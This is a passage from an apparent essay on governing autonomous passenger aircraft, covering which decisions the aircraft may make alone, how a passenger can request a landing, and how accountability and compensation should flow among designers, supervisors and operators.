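The passenger's consent is not among the five, which seems correct. Regulators and operators would decide beforehand which decisions the aircraft may make alone, which need a person's confirmation, and which it may make in an emergency, subject to later review. These levels resemble Qin and colleagues' authority modes, except that someone on the ground takes the pilot's place.

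The passenger should still have some say. She could get a plain notice before boarding, a way to talk to a person, and a button that requests a landing at the next safe site. The button should not command a landing, because she cannot know whether the nearest roof is clear. If the aircraft does not land, the operator should be able to tell her why at the time, or afterwards if the radio is not working.

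Yi wants accountability to follow the whole chain of decisions, from the designer who set the system's objectives to the human supervisor who was expected to intervene. This is fair to the supervisor, who might otherwise take the blame for a failure they had little control over. But an injured passenger could wait years while five or six parties blame each other. The operator should compensate her first and then recover the money from the others, as insurers of self-driving cars do in Britain.
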